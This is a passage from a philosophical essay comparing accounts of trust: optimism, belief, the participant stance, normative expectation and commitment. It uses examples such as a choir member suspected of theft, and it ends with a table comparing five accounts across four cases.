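Odds of 6 to 8 are a probability of 6/14, or about 43 per cent. The auditor asks to see her bank statements.

Ruth has the same facts. When she hears that Nora left late, she pictures Nora stacking chairs after everyone else had gone home. When she hears about the bicycle, she remembers Nora complaining about her old one for years. Ruth doesn't see either fact as a clue, so if she put a number on Nora's guilt, it would still be 1 in 9, or about 11 per cent. But she probably won't. She is wondering who else had a key and how Nora is coping.

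On Jones's account, Ruth's trust would differ from an auditor's prediction in two ways even if they agreed on how likely Nora was to have stolen the money. An auditor who took the clues less seriously might also arrive at 11 per cent, but he would still treat Nora as a suspect and watch for more evidence. He also needn't care why she is unlikely to be guilty. It would suit him just as well if she were too timid to steal, whereas Ruth takes it for granted that Nora wouldn't steal from people who were counting on her.

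Ruth's trust may also go further than her beliefs. If pressed, she might admit that nothing she knows rules out Nora's guilt, and then go back to worrying about Nora. The auditor couldn't come to share her attitude just by deciding to. He could agree to stop asking questions for the sake of harmony in the choir, but that wouldn't make the late visit look innocent to him. At most, he could get to know Nora, pay attention to what counts in her favour, and find after a while that he had begun to trust her. Faulkner recognises an affective sense of "trust" alongside the predictive one, and says that people who trust in the affective sense, as Ruth does, neither doubt nor make a rational assessment.

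### When the optimism is justified

Jones thinks trust can be justified when the corresponding belief would not be, and that how much evidence trust needs varies with the circumstances. If trust were a belief, Ruth would be justified in trusting Nora only as far as the evidence supported Nora's innocence.

Whether trust is reasonable depends partly on what Jones calls climate. It is reasonable to start out trusting a stranger in a town where people hand in lost wallets, but not in a police state full of informers. It also matters what you are trusting someone with, what role they have, and how bad it would be if you were wrong. This last factor distinguishes optimism from belief. Nora is equally likely to be a thief whether she looks after the choir's cash or the savings of two hundred pensioners, but optimism that is reasonable in the first case might be reckless in the second.

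Jones also asks what sort of truster a person is. Someone who has repeatedly fallen for charming liars should give little weight to her warm feelings towards a charming new business partner. Someone who grew up hearing that people from the other side of town were thieves should be just as wary of her suspicions of them.

This last factor helps with a difficulty about justifying trust. Checking up on a person tends to destroy trust in them, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it would be odd if what justified an attitude also destroyed it. Ruth does not have to check up on Nora to ask herself whether she has generally been a good judge of her friends.

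### Is optimism without belief just hope?

Suppose your cousin has borrowed money from you four times and never paid you back. He asks for another £200, and you lend it to him, hoping he will repay you. Few people would say you trust him to repay it. But if trust doesn't require belief, it isn't obvious why this doesn't count as trust.

Cogley thinks Jones's account can't exclude such cases, and he points to her remark that trusting is "more like hoping than like predicting". His example is Elizabeth Edwards, whose husband John, a former candidate for the American presidency, had had an affair. She might decide to stop ringing John's aides while he travels. If she stops because she believes he will be faithful, she trusts him. But she might be unsure of him and stop only because her worrying upsets the children, or because she wants to find out what he does when nobody is checking. Cogley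 says she would then be gambling on him. He therefore replaces Jones's optimism with a belief that the other person's good will and competence will cover your dealings with her *because* she will be moved by your counting on her.

Jones has a good answer to the example of the cousin. You can hope for things you consider very unlikely, but optimism in her sense is a way of seeing someone, and you don't see your cousin in a good light. You notice his new shoes, and when he says he will ring on Friday, you expect an excuse. On her account, then, you don't trust him, and the example counts only against the unfortunate comparison of optimism with hope.

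Hieronymi's more difficult objection concerns people who are merely unsure. She takes an example from Holton, the trust circle used in drama classes. One person stands inside a ring of others, closes her eyes, and falls backwards for them to catch her. Holton thinks this person can decide to trust the others even if she is very uncertain that they will catch her. Hieronymi distinguishes two cases. If the person believes they will catch her, she can dismiss any fear as irrational, like a fear of the dark. If she is in real doubt, her fear is reasonable, and she needs some further reason to fall, such as wanting to bring the group together. In that case, Hieronymi says, she entrusts her body to them but doesn't fully trust them.

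Hieronymi supports this with an example. You have arranged to meet someone at a restaurant to plan an event, and then you learn that all her friends are celebrating at her favourite place that evening. You doubt that she will come, but you go anyway, and she is there. If you told her how you had overcome your doubts, she would probably be more bothered that you had doubted her than impressed by your decision.

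Nora might feel the same. She wants Ruth to believe her, not merely to act as if Nora were innocent. Ruth might sit next to her at rehearsals because she thinks friends should stand by each other, but that thought is no evidence about the money, so it can't be Ruth's reason for believing her. Hieronymi concludes that we trust people to do something only to the extent that we believe they will do it, and that this belief must rest on their trustworthiness.

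Hieronymi also argues more generally against treating trust as an attitude separate from belief. We adopt some states of mind, such as belief, by answering a question. We can adopt others at will, for instance by picturing world peace. Others, such as hunger, happen to us, and we manage them as best we can. Trust isn't like hunger, because it can be unjustified. If it were like picturing something, we could trust people insincerely, just to please them. She thinks this leaves beliefs and intentions formed for certain reasons as the best models for trust.

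But fear doesn't fit any of these descriptions well. Nobody can become afraid just to please someone else, but fear can be unjustified, as when you are afraid of a harmless spider. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of Jones's 2012 article "Trustworthiness", compares trust to fear. Fear is a fitting response to what is dangerous, and trust is a fitting response to people who are trustworthy. Hieronymi admits that many attitudes don't fit neatly into any of her groups, so her argument doesn't force us to model trust on belief.

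There also seem to be cases of belief without trust. For example, a man stopped drinking six years ago, and his wife believes, on excellent evidence, that he has given it up for good. She would bet the house on it. But she doesn't quite trust him, and whenever he comes home late, she stands close enough to smell his breath. Hieronymi could say that part of the wife still doubts him. Hieronymi also allows that trusting someone may essentially involve feeling a certain way, as long as the reasons for it bear on whether that person will do what they are trusted to do. So she could also say that the wife lacks a feeling that trust requires. She and Jones would then agree about what the wife lacks, but they would still disagree about whether someone can be justified in trusting when the evidence doesn't justify believing.

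Jones later became less sure of the contrast between belief and emotion. In *Response to Nancy Daukas*, Jones (2012) recalls that belief had once seemed the easy half, but that the more she thought about emotions, the more she felt "my grip on belief weakening". *Trust in the guise of belief* lists Baier, Hieronymi and Arnon Keren among those who treat trust as a kind of belief, and Jones and Faulkner among those who don't. It also mentions a third view, on which trust is unlike any other state of mind because it both matches the world, as beliefs are supposed to, and makes the world match it, as intentions are supposed to.

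### Trusting someone to make them trustworthy

Parents who lend a teenager the car in the hope of making him more responsible seem to be trying to get him to live up to their trust. They may half expect him to misuse the car, in which case they are neither optimistic about him nor convinced that he is trustworthy. If they still trust him, Jones is wrong that trust requires optimism, and Hieronymi is wrong that it requires conviction.

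Hieronymi can say that the parents don't fully trust their son, and that he could fairly complain about this if he had given them no cause for doubt. But by 2004 Jones had conceded that optimism is typical of trust, though not essential to it. On her later view, parents like these trust their son in the sense that they think he *ought* to bring the car back undamaged, a normative expectation they can have without predicting that he will.

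But a landlord who demands three months' deposit from a tenant he distrusts also believes that the tenant ought to pay the rent. Jones's 2004 paper "Trust and Terror" excludes the landlord by adding that someone who trusts accepts being vulnerable and, for the time being, stops looking for ways to become less so. The parents do this when they hand over the keys and don't follow in another car.

The philosopher Victoria McGeer goes further and thinks trust is most substantial when the evidence doesn't support it. In her view, the parents' hope can have a "galvanizing effect" on how their son sees himself, and their trust is rational if he is likely to respond to it. She prefers this explanation to Philip Pettit's appeal to the desire for esteem, which she thinks stops working once people notice someone is using it to manage them. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* agrees that people sometimes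 become what hopeful trusters take them to be.

But McGeer's condition reintroduces belief. If the parents think their son is likely to respond, they already believe that he will probably look after the car, although he wouldn't have done so without their trust. If they don't think he is likely to respond, they have no reason to regard their trust as rational in McGeer's way. The *Notes to Trust* suggest that a little evidence in such cases is enough for those who deny that we can trust at will. Perhaps most parents have that much, since they have usually seen their son behave responsibly about something.

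In *Therapeutic trust*, Carter (2022) rejects both Hieronymi's and Jones's accounts. He divides therapeutic trust into two kinds, default and overriding, and derives each from a different competence in trusting. If he is right, the parents may be exercising a skill that is partly their own, and we shouldn't judge them only by what they believe about their son.

### Is it rational to resist the evidence?

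Ruth seems to be mistakenly counting Nora's ten honest years twice, first in setting her starting odds, as the auditor did, and again in explaining away the late visit and the bicycle. She would be right to discount the late visit if she had often seen Nora stacking chairs after rehearsals, but she has told the auditor everything she knows.

Her resistance needn't last. Suppose a bank statement shows that someone paid £900 into Nora's account the next morning, and that this is fifty times as likely if she is guilty. The auditor's odds rise from 6/8 to 300/8, a probability of about 97 per cent. If Ruth accepts that the statement is a clue, her odds rise from 1/8 to 50/8, or about 86 per cent, so she too must conclude that Nora probably did it. But if she explains the statement away as well, perhaps by supposing that another keyholder is framing her friend, she may never find out that she was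 wrong.

One defence of Ruth is that trust can be rational because of the good it does. A patient in an emergency room has reason to trust the doctors because trusting them will keep her calm, and trusting a brother may be part of having a loving relationship with him. Hieronymi's point about reasons applies here too. Ruth may know that her friendship with Nora won't survive suspicion, but this doesn't make Nora less likely to have taken the money.

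Keren tries to explain the resistance while treating trust as a belief. He argues that if you trust someone, you see yourself as having a reason not to take precautions against her letting you down, and weighing the evidence against her would be such a precaution. This describes someone who refuses to read an anonymous letter about her husband. But Ruth isn't refusing to consider the late visit, because it never struck her as evidence. Jones explains Ruth's case better, and her case is more worrying than that of the letter because she doesn't know she is overlooking anything.

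Cogley doubts that this shows trust is a feeling, because beliefs can bias us too. He cites the halo effect, in which a good overall opinion of someone improves our opinion of their particular traits. The psychologist Edward Thorndike discovered it when he asked army officers to rate their men and found that soldiers rated highly on one quality tended to be rated highly on the others. Cogley is right that we can't tell from Othello's blindness alone what kind of attitude caused it. But several of his examples of the halo effect begin with finding someone likeable or good-looking, and liking a person isn't purely a matter of belief.

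Jones's 2019 article "Trust, Distrust, and Affective Looping" suggests a different defence of Ruth. Fear and contempt drive out trust, and esteem and empathy drive out distrust, because each of these feelings changes how we interpret what people say and do. The new interpretation then seems to justify the feeling. If the choir's chairman has always looked down on Nora, the bicycle will seem damning to him, and her denial will sound rehearsed. So people who give up trusting may become suspicious rather than neutral like the auditor, and suspicion distorts the evidence just as much. This doesn't excuse Ruth's double counting, but it means she can't assume she would see more clearly if she stopped trusting her friend.

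### Betrayal and what friends owe each other

Suppose Nora did take the money. Jones's original account implies that Ruth was too optimistic about Nora and wrong to expect her to be moved by the choir's reliance on her. But people can also be too optimistic about the weather without feeling betrayed by it, so the account doesn't explain why Ruth can feel betrayed.

Cogley complains that philosophers have used betrayal as a test for trust without examining betrayal itself. He points out that people who feel betrayed may be angry, sad or disgusted, but so may people who feel disappointed, and the two feelings can be equally intense. He concludes that the feelings differ in what they are about. Feeling betrayed means being upset that someone has ruptured an important relationship, which is why it would be absurd to describe Elizabeth Edwards as disappointed by her husband's affair.

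Cogley argues that some relationships consist partly of norms. If a friend snubs you and you ask her, "Aren't we friends?", she will understand that you are making a claim on her, not asking about her feelings. One of these norms is that a friend owes you good will because she *should* be moved by the fact that you are counting on her. Cogley thereby turns Jones's second condition into something that people owe each other. The norm explains why a truster is entitled to good will and a confidence trickster is not.

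You can be wrong about the entitlement and still trust. Cogley imagines a man who cheats on his lover but relies on the lover to be faithful. Because the man won't be faithful himself, he has no right to his lover's fidelity, so his trust is unreasonable.

Cogley is right that trust can't be betrayed unless the truster has some claim on the other person, but he ties that claim too closely to personal relationships. A customer whose dry cleaner returns her new shirt torn will probably be angry and disappointed, but Cogley says that if she doesn't feel betrayed, she didn't trust the cleaner in the sense that interests him. He would have to say the same about a passer-by who deliberately sends you the wrong way. But you seem to have trusted the passer-by, and she wronged you even though you had no relationship with her. Jones later came to think that all trust involves normative expectations,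 which need not depend on a friendship or a marriage.

### The 2012 revision

In "Trustworthiness", Jones dropped good will from her account because she decided the term was either too narrow or too vague. She also changed her method. Philosophers had been testing definitions against their intuitions about examples, but their intuitions differed, and nobody could say whose should count. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* asks instead why people need these concepts when they already have reliance and reliability.

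Its answer starts from the different ways we depend on things. You can build embankments against a river, but the river can't anticipate what you will do. Dogs can anticipate one another, so when one signals that it is about to attack, another can submit. Human beings can also take into account that someone else's plans depend on them. If you are counting on me to bring the tent, I can treat that as a reason to bring it, and you can count on me to do so.

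People don't always depend on each other in this way. A share trader may hold on to his shares because he thinks that everyone else expects everyone else to sell. He is considering what other people think, but he doesn't expect any of them to act differently because he is depending on them. Jones thinks the concept of reliance is enough to describe this case. We need the concepts of trust and trustworthiness for people who respond to the fact that someone depends on them, partly so that we can encourage them to do it, as parents do when they remind a child that others are counting on her.

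Jones therefore defines B as trustworthy towards A in some domain if and only if B is competent in it and would treat the fact that A was counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Such a reason can be outweighed, though not easily, so a trustworthy person either does what she is counted on to do or has a good excuse. She must also be able to tell what people are counting on her for. Otherwise she will keep letting them down because she is too slow to notice, or become a busybody because she sees dependence everywhere.

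Jones no longer requires any particular motive for this response. A friend may respond to your reliance because she is fond of you, and a doctor because she is conscientious. But some motives, such as fear, don't qualify. A frightened person also keeps careful track of what you expect of her, but only to work out what you might punish. As a test, Jones suggests imagining that this person is still afraid of you but knows that you can't punish her on this occasion. She would then have no reason to do what you are counting on her to do.

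Self-interest fails in the same way, and Jones uses Hardin's own example from Dostoevsky against him. Trifonov kept track of what the colonel expected only while it was in his interest to do so.

Jones also argues against the view that people are trustworthy if they are likely enough to do what you want, whatever their reasons. On that view, you could call someone trustworthy without saying anything about how they respond to you. The word would cover people who act from fear, vanity, habit and virtue, and they have so little in common that calling them trustworthy would explain nothing except that they were likely to do what you wanted. There would also be no general way to make people more trustworthy. But Jones concedes in a note that treating *trust* as an estimate of risk can explain some things. This is an important concession to social scientists, who mostly want to explain why people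 cooperate.

### What the change gains and costs

The new definition deals easily with several cases that were problems for Baier's account. A doctor who can't stand her patient may still treat his reliance on her as a compelling reason to be careful. A soldier who hates the men with the white flag may still hold his fire because they are counting on him to. And a passer-by giving you directions may be moved by the thought that you will miss your train if she sends you the wrong way.

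Jones is therefore fairly hopeful about life in large cities, where people move often and disagree about values. If trustworthiness required good will or long relationships, it would be scarce there. She thinks most of us are almost trustworthy towards a great many people, because sympathy makes us notice when someone depends on us, but we often don't give that dependence enough weight. Removing a conflict of interest may be enough to change that, as when a firm stops paying its financial advisers a commission on what they sell.

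The definition also allows criminals to be trustworthy towards each other, which was awkward for the view that trust relies on moral integrity. Jones accepts that trustworthiness isn't a virtue. For example, a spy might join the command of a genocidal army that counts on her to help with the killing, while the resistance counts on her to stop it. She can be trustworthy towards one side only by being untrustworthy towards the other. Jones argues that honesty is different because it could never require the spy to lie, even though justice might.

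The test Jones uses against fear may exclude people she wants to include. Suppose a doctor is still conscientious but discovers that she has no duty to a certain patient. If she then stops caring that he is counting on her, his reliance seems to have mattered to her only as a sign of her duty. Jones would answer that responding to patients' reliance is part of being a conscientious doctor, whereas responding to people's reliance isn't part of being afraid of them. This answer works for a doctor who cares about her patients' needs, but a doctor who cares only about following the rules is harder to tell apart from someone who fears breaking them.

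The trickster also remains a problem for Jones. His victim responds to his apparent reliance as a trustworthy person would, and Jones thinks trust is the fitting response to trustworthiness. So nothing seems to show that he doesn't trust his victim, unless trusting her also means holding that she owes him this response. Jones therefore needs the normative expectation that she herself later accepted.

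Small children raise a different problem. Jones says we can count on people without being conscious of it, so a mother can be trustworthy towards her baby in the new sense. But Faulkner's point about infants still applies, since a baby can't expect its mother to respond to the thought that it depends on her. The "basal trust" that Jones describes in her 2004 paper offers a partial answer. It is a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines, and it isn't trust in anyone to do anything in particular. If babies have this kind of trust, they don't need to think about what moves their mothers. But then neither version of Jones's definition describes the trust that people start with.

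Good will also explained why we might hope that people would help us even if we weren't counting on them, which responsiveness does not. A sister who visits you in hospital because you are counting on her is trustworthy on the new definition, but you might have hoped that she would come even if you had told her not to bother.

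## Must the missing ingredient be a motive?

Hardin, Baier and, in 1996, Jones all distinguish trust from mere reliance by what the truster thinks will move the other person. Suppose you trust your sister to visit you in hospital. On Hardin's view, you expect her to come because she wants to stay close to you. On Baier's, you expect her to come because she wishes you well, and on Jones's, partly because she knows you are counting on her. Their critics think you can trust your sister without any view about her motives, as long as you regard her in a certain way or think she owes you the visit.

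The trouble philosophers have had finding the right motive makes it attractive to look for an ingredient other than a motive. An affectionate sister, a doctor who treats a patient purely from duty despite disliking her, and a soldier who respects a white flag don't seem to share a motive, but we can hold all of them responsible if they let someone down.

### The participant stance

In a 1994 paper, Richard Holton based his account of trust on an idea from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. Strawson pointed out that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to our dealings with people we treat as responsible for how they behave towards us. We can also treat a person as something to manage or predict. A nurse whose delirious patient shouts insults at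 her works out how to calm him and doesn't take it personally.

Holton calls the first of these attitudes the participant stance, and he thinks trust is relying on someone while taking that stance toward them. You trust someone to do something when you rely on them to do it and are ready to feel betrayed if they don't and grateful if they do.

In Holton's example, a rock climber can take hold of either a rope or her partner's hand, and thinks they are equally reliable. Trusting her partner would bring them a little closer, which gives her a reason to take his hand instead of the rope. Her confidence is the same either way, so it can't be what distinguishes trusting her partner from relying on the rope. She can also trust him without a theory about why he will hold on.

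Wright defends Holton's view with a version of the white flag case. Some soldiers surrender to an army whose culture they hardly know, so they have no idea how it will respond to the flag. They would still feel betrayed if it shot them, and Wright counts this as trust without any expectation. Wright also uses gratitude to separate the participant stance from ordinary expectation. Someone who merely expects you to do as you were asked will be satisfied when you do it, whereas someone who trusted you will be gratified. This is plausible when a stranger hands in your wallet, but less so in a happy marriage of thirty years. The husband doesn't feel grateful every time his wife goes to a conference and stays faithful, and if he did, she might suspect that he had doubted her.

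A more serious difficulty is that we take the participant stance towards people, not towards tasks. Suppose the woman who shares your office always goes out at one o'clock, and you use the time to make private phone calls. You rely on her to go out. You also treat her as a responsible person, since you would resent an insult from her. But you don't trust her to go out at one, and if she stayed at her desk you could hardly feel betrayed.

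Holton can answer that your readiness to feel betrayed must concern what you are relying on her for. This gives the right verdict but doesn't explain why you are ready to feel betrayed by her insults and not by her staying in. The obvious explanation is that you believe she owes you some courtesy but not an empty office. If so, the readiness to feel betrayed is a good sign of trust, but your belief about what she owes you explains why you have it.

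A follower of Strawson might deny that the belief comes first. On this view, to think that someone owes you something just is to be ready to resent it if they don't provide it, so nothing deeper explains the stance. But people can be ready to feel betrayed when they have no right to be, like a man who expects his ex-girlfriend never to see anyone else. On Holton's account he can count as trusting her, but the account doesn't explain why he has no right to feel betrayed when she goes on a date.

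### Expecting it of someone

Some philosophers therefore start from what people owe one another. In *Moral Repair* (2006), Margaret Urban Walker describes trust as relying on people to behave as they should, on the understanding that they are answerable if they don't. We often trust this way out of habit, without noticing, as when you stand on a crowded railway platform without wondering whether anyone will push you. Nickel argued in 2007 that when you trust someone to do something, you take them to have an obligation to do it. This explains why trusters are ready to blame people who let them down, and why Kant's neighbours would have had no complaint if he had overslept.

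You can think that a habitual liar ought to tell you the truth without trusting him to do it, so trust must involve more than a normative expectation. Dormandy explores how little more it might need. She imagines dangling from a cliff when the only person who can pull her up is her bitterest enemy. She thinks her enemy will probably let her fall, but she asks for help anyway, hoping that her enemy will respond to her plight or to what anyone would owe her. Dormandy suggests, without insisting, that this may be trust. It seems more natural to say that she has a claim on her enemy and no better option. Her enemy would certainly wrong her by letting her fall, but she would have grabbed a branch, however weak it looked, if that had been her best chance.

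Faulkner adds an expectation about what the other person will do and why. He distinguishes two kinds of trust. In both, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A relies on B to do something.

- In predictive trust, A also believes that B will do it.
- In affective trust, A also expects that B *ought* to prove dependable, and that B *will* prove dependable for that reason.

Suppose a mechanic tells you that your car needs new brakes, and you don't ask anyone else for a quote. If that's because you've heard that inspectors are visiting local garages this month and think he won't risk cheating anyone, your trust is predictive. If he overcharges you, you can demand your money back, because cheating customers is wrong whatever they expected. But on Faulkner's view he hasn't betrayed your trust, since you only made a bad prediction. Now suppose you think he ought to be honest with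 you because you know nothing about brakes and depend on him, and that he will be honest for this reason. Then your trust is affective, and he betrays it if he cheats you.

Faulkner also points out that a trustworthy person must respond to your dependence in the right way. A dishonest mechanic responds to it by adding £200 to the bill because you can't tell a worn brake pad from a new one, while an honest mechanic treats your ignorance as a reason to be careful with you. When we call the honest mechanic trustworthy, we judge that he acts appropriately as well as describing what moves him. Faulkner thinks Hardin's account is inadequate because it leaves out this judgment.

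Affective trust still involves motives, however, because it includes an expectation about why the other person will come through. *Good Will Hunting* (2023), a defence of Baier, treats this as a general feature of normative-expectation accounts. They require the truster to believe that the other person feels obligated and will act from that sense of obligation, whereas Baier requires a belief that the other person cares. If that is right, Baier's critics have replaced one motive, good will, with another, a sense of duty, and we can ask whether duty fits every case, just as we asked of good will. *Good Will Hunting* keeps the caring motive, which it understands as a willingness to take care of the truster's interests.

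The description fits Faulkner, but Nickel requires only that the truster takes the other person to *have* an obligation. You can think a man is obliged to pay you without knowing whether he feels obliged.

### The colleague with too much lunch

Katherine Hawley tries to explain trust without appealing to motives. In her account, which she gave in 2014 and developed in her 2019 book *How To Be Trustworthy*, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment.

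Hawley's main example is a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work because she is bad at judging quantities. You have noticed this, so you bring nothing and eat what she leaves. One day she is hungry and eats her whole lunch. You may well be disappointed, but she doesn't owe you an apology, and it would be odd to feel betrayed.

Hawley then adds a commitment to the example. You and your colleague enjoy eating together regularly. She tells you what she plans to bring tomorrow, and you say you are looking forward to it. If she turns up with nothing and you go hungry, it now seems reasonable to feel betrayed and to expect an apology. You were already relying on her for lunch, but now she has indicated that you can.

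In the first version, you are relying on your colleague's poor judgement, so Baier would agree that you don't trust her. Baier's and Hawley's accounts differ if your colleague instead brings extra food because she is kind and likes to see you eat properly. You count on her kindness, but she has never told you that you can. If she brings nothing one day, Baier's account implies that she may have let down your trust. Hawley's implies that she hasn't, which seems better. If you asked her for an apology, she might reasonably feel that you had turned a favour into a duty.

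Hawley uses "commitment" very broadly. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, quotes her as allowing commitments that are implicit or explicit, weighty or trivial, welcome or unwelcome. People can acquire commitments by promising, or have them by default or because of their role. A lifeguard is committed to watching the swimmers even if she never promised them she would.

### The argument from distrust

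Hawley's strongest argument concerns distrust and depends on Jones's view that there is a neutral space between trust and distrust. D'Cruz explains in *Trust and Distrust* that distrusting someone is also more than not relying on them. If you discover that you have wrongly distrusted a friend, you may feel remorse and ask her to forgive you, but you have nothing to apologise for if you discover only that she is more sociable than you had thought.

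Hawley doesn't rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be wrong, and even rather offensive, to say that she distrusts them to do it. If they surprised her with a bottle, she wouldn't need to apologise for having doubted them. Distrusting someone therefore requires something more than not relying on them.

According to Dormandy, Hawley rejects three accounts of distrust that someone who explains trust by good motives might give. If distrust were just the absence of trust, Hawley would distrust her colleagues about the champagne, since she doesn't think they have any motive to buy it. If distrust meant thinking that someone bears you ill will, you could not distrust a salesman who has nothing against you and simply wants to get rich. If distrust meant thinking that someone wants to stop you getting what you want, you would have to distrust an honourable person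 who runs your opponent's election campaign and does everything she legitimately can to make you lose. You can't rely on her to help you win, but you needn't distrust her.

The commitment account handles all of these cases. For Hawley, to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and yet not rely on them to meet it. Her colleagues have no commitment to buy champagne, and the campaign manager has no commitment to help you, so the question of trust or distrust doesn't arise. The salesman does have a commitment to tell you the truth about the car, and you distrust him because you don't rely on him to meet it. The account also explains why people sometimes want neither trust nor distrust. In D'Cruz's example, someone who enjoys bringing snacks to staff meetings may not want her colleagues to count on her for them. She can avoid this by not committing herself, and then nobody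 will think her untrustworthy if she comes without any.

Dormandy notes that a defender of motives could deny that trust and distrust need matching explanations. A single explanation would be neater, but we have little reason to assume that one fits both attitudes.

A less defensive answer is that commitments may determine when trust and distrust are in question at all, while motives determine which we have. On this view, you trust the salesman if you think he is committed to telling you the truth and you rely on him to do so from honesty or concern for you. You distrust him if you think he is committed but doubt his honesty, concern or competence. The champagne and the election campaign then cause no difficulty, because neither involves a commitment. So Hawley's argument supports adding commitments to an account of trust, but it doesn't show that we should leave motives out.

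### When the definition seems to fail

Tallant shows that Hawley's definition of distrust is at least too simple. A shopper named Hilary is sure that an online retailer would deliver a present in time for Christmas, and he knows that the company is committed to doing so. But he buys the present in a local shop because he wants to support it and save a little money. He believes the company has a commitment but doesn't rely on the company to meet it, so by Hawley's definition he distrusts the company. The obvious repair is to add that you distrust someone only if you don't rely on them for the reason that you doubt they will meet their commitment.

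In another of Tallant's cases, Elizabeth has ordered food for an important work dinner. A friend texts her that the caterers, though sincere, are hopeless. She firmly believes that the food won't arrive on time, but it is too late to arrange anything else, so she carries on and hopes. Tallant objects that Elizabeth still thinks the caterers have a commitment and still relies on them, so Hawley must say that Elizabeth trusts them.

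Hawley can answer the case as Tallant describes it, because she accepts Holton's view that you can't rely on someone to do something if you are convinced that they won't. On that view, Elizabeth has stopped relying on the caterers and is only hoping. But if Elizabeth instead thinks the food has an even chance of arriving, she can still rely on the caterers, as the hiker relied on the footbridge, and she still believes that they are committed. It seems wrong to say that she trusts them, so the commitment account also needs some minimum of confidence.

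Two other objections depend on an ambiguity in the word "committed". D'Cruz describes a nephew who has just qualified as a lawyer and badly wants to represent you in a difficult case. You don't doubt his commitment, but you turn him down because he lacks experience. Tallant describes a gambler who bets his last money on Ash, a runner who has declared that he is there to win but has hardly any chance of winning. The gambler relies on Ash and knows that he is committed, but doesn't seem to trust him to win.

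The nephew and the runner are committed in the sense of being determined. Hawley needs commitment in the sense of being bound, as you are by a promise. The nephew isn't bound to represent you until you accept his offer, and Ash's remarks to an interviewer don't bind him to win for anyone. Tallant doubts that we have any reason to reinterpret Ash's words, apart from wanting to save Hawley's theory. But we draw this distinction all the time. A woman who is determined to run a marathon may not owe it to anybody, and she may not be determined to make a visit she owes her brother.

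In Tallant's hardest case for Hawley, a crime boss is blackmailing a man named Smith, who has agreed to rob a shop. A detective named Alice learns of the agreement and plans a trap around the robbery. At the last minute Smith defies the blackmailer and stays at home. Alice believed he was committed to the robbery and relied on him to carry it out, but he didn't betray her, since he had never spoken to her.

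Hawley could reply that blackmail can't create a genuine commitment. She gives a similar answer about the confidence trickster, who knows that his victim isn't really committed to sending him money. However, the case works just as well if Smith is a willing partner who has given his word. Requiring the commitment to be to the truster might help, but it would exclude too much. If your brother has promised your mother a lift to the hospital, you can trust him to take her, although he has promised you nothing. Perhaps a truster must at least be on the side of the person who is owed the commitment, as you are and Alice is not.

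Tallant prefers to replace commitment with "ought". On his account, you trust someone to do something if you believe that they ought to do it and would do it if called upon. Different senses of "ought" then give different kinds of trust. Hilary thinks that a friend who has promised to water his plants morally ought to do so. Alice thinks only that Smith ought to be at the shop by ten, the way a train ought to be here by now. The account handles Alice's case well, but an obligation and a forecast have little in common besides the word "ought", so it is doubtful that Tallant has identified a single attitude that Hilary and Alice share.

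### Trust without a commitment

Hawley discusses a case in which people have obligations but no commitments. A town in the Wild West has an uneasy truce, but everyone knows that no rules apply in the desert outside it. Two armed strangers meet in the desert. Each has a moral obligation not to shoot the other, but neither has promised anything, even implicitly. Hawley thinks it would be inappropriate for them to trust or distrust each other in this respect. If one shot the other, he would show many vices, but not untrustworthiness.

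Tallant replies that trust can exist where it isn't appropriate. If one of the strangers believes, however foolishly, that travellers in the desert have a duty not to shoot each other, and leaves his gun in its holster for that reason, he trusts the other man. Hawley can accept this if the stranger thinks that travellers are committed to one another. But the case raises a question about strangers in safer places, such as the people on a railway platform, who have promised you no more than the men in the desert have promised each other.

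Hawley can explain some of our trust in strangers through what they say. She thinks that asserting something creates a commitment, so a passer-by who tells you the way to the station is committed to telling the truth, though she didn't have to answer. Hawley has to explain our trust in the people on the platform by appealing to commitments that people have by default in a peaceful society. This may be right, but it leaves the idea of a commitment with very little content. Jones gave up the term "good will" because it had come to cover any positive motive. "Commitment" could likewise come to cover anything we feel entitled to expect of people, and it would then no longer explain why we feel entitled to expect it.

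Infants present a different problem. Their parents have a commitment to look after them, by virtue of being parents, but a newborn can't believe in it. Nickel's account has the same problem, since a newborn can't believe in obligations either. Faulkner's affective trust requires even more, because the baby would have to think that its mother ought to respond to its needs. Holton's view does slightly better. We might see a hungry baby's screaming when nobody comes as a primitive form of protest, although the baby screams in much the same way when it has wind.

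The primitive trust that Coliva describes comes before the ability to form justified beliefs, and we need it to acquire that ability. This would explain why none of the definitions fits a newborn. Those definitions may describe what trust becomes once a child can understand promises and blame.

### Keeping a commitment out of fear

The tenant with the camera knows that locking the front door is part of the caretaker's job, so she believes he has a commitment to doing it. She also relies on him to do it. By Hawley's definition, she trusts him, even though she thinks he would leave the door open if the camera broke.

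Hawley could accept this. If the caretaker fails to lock the door, the tenant has a legitimate complaint against him, which she wouldn't have against a faulty lock. But she would have the same complaint if she had expected him to forget and gone downstairs to lock it herself. The complaint comes from what he owes her, so it doesn't show that she trusted him.

Alternatively, Hawley could stress the words "rely on them to meet that commitment". A caretaker who locks the door only because of the camera does what he is committed to doing, but the commitment makes no difference to him. If trust means relying on someone to act *because* they are committed, the tenant with the camera doesn't trust him. This verdict is more natural, but it brings back a motive, since trust then involves a view about why the other person will act. The motive need not be warm, and even the doctor who can't stand her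 patient could have it.

Faulkner avoids the difficulty because he includes this kind of motive from the start. On Holton's account, whether the tenant trusts the caretaker depends on her feelings. If she would feel betrayed on finding the door open, she trusts the caretaker, whether or not there is a camera.

The table applies five accounts to this case and three others.

| Does the truster trust? | Encapsulated interest | Good will | Participant stance | Affective trust | Commitment |
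|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, in a doctor who dislikes him but acts from duty | No | Only if duty counts as good will | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tenant with the camera, in the caretaker | No | No | If she would feel betrayed | No | Yes |
| Police detective, in her paid informer | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Newborn, in its mother | No | Yes, according to Baier | Doubtful | No | No |

Many people would answer yes for the patient and the newborn, and no for the tenant and the detective. The good-will account gives the same answers if good will includes a sense of duty. But four cases can't settle the matter, because the commitment account would have done better if the table had included the kind colleague who brings nothing to share one day, or the honourable campaign manager.

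### What to do when the plan fails

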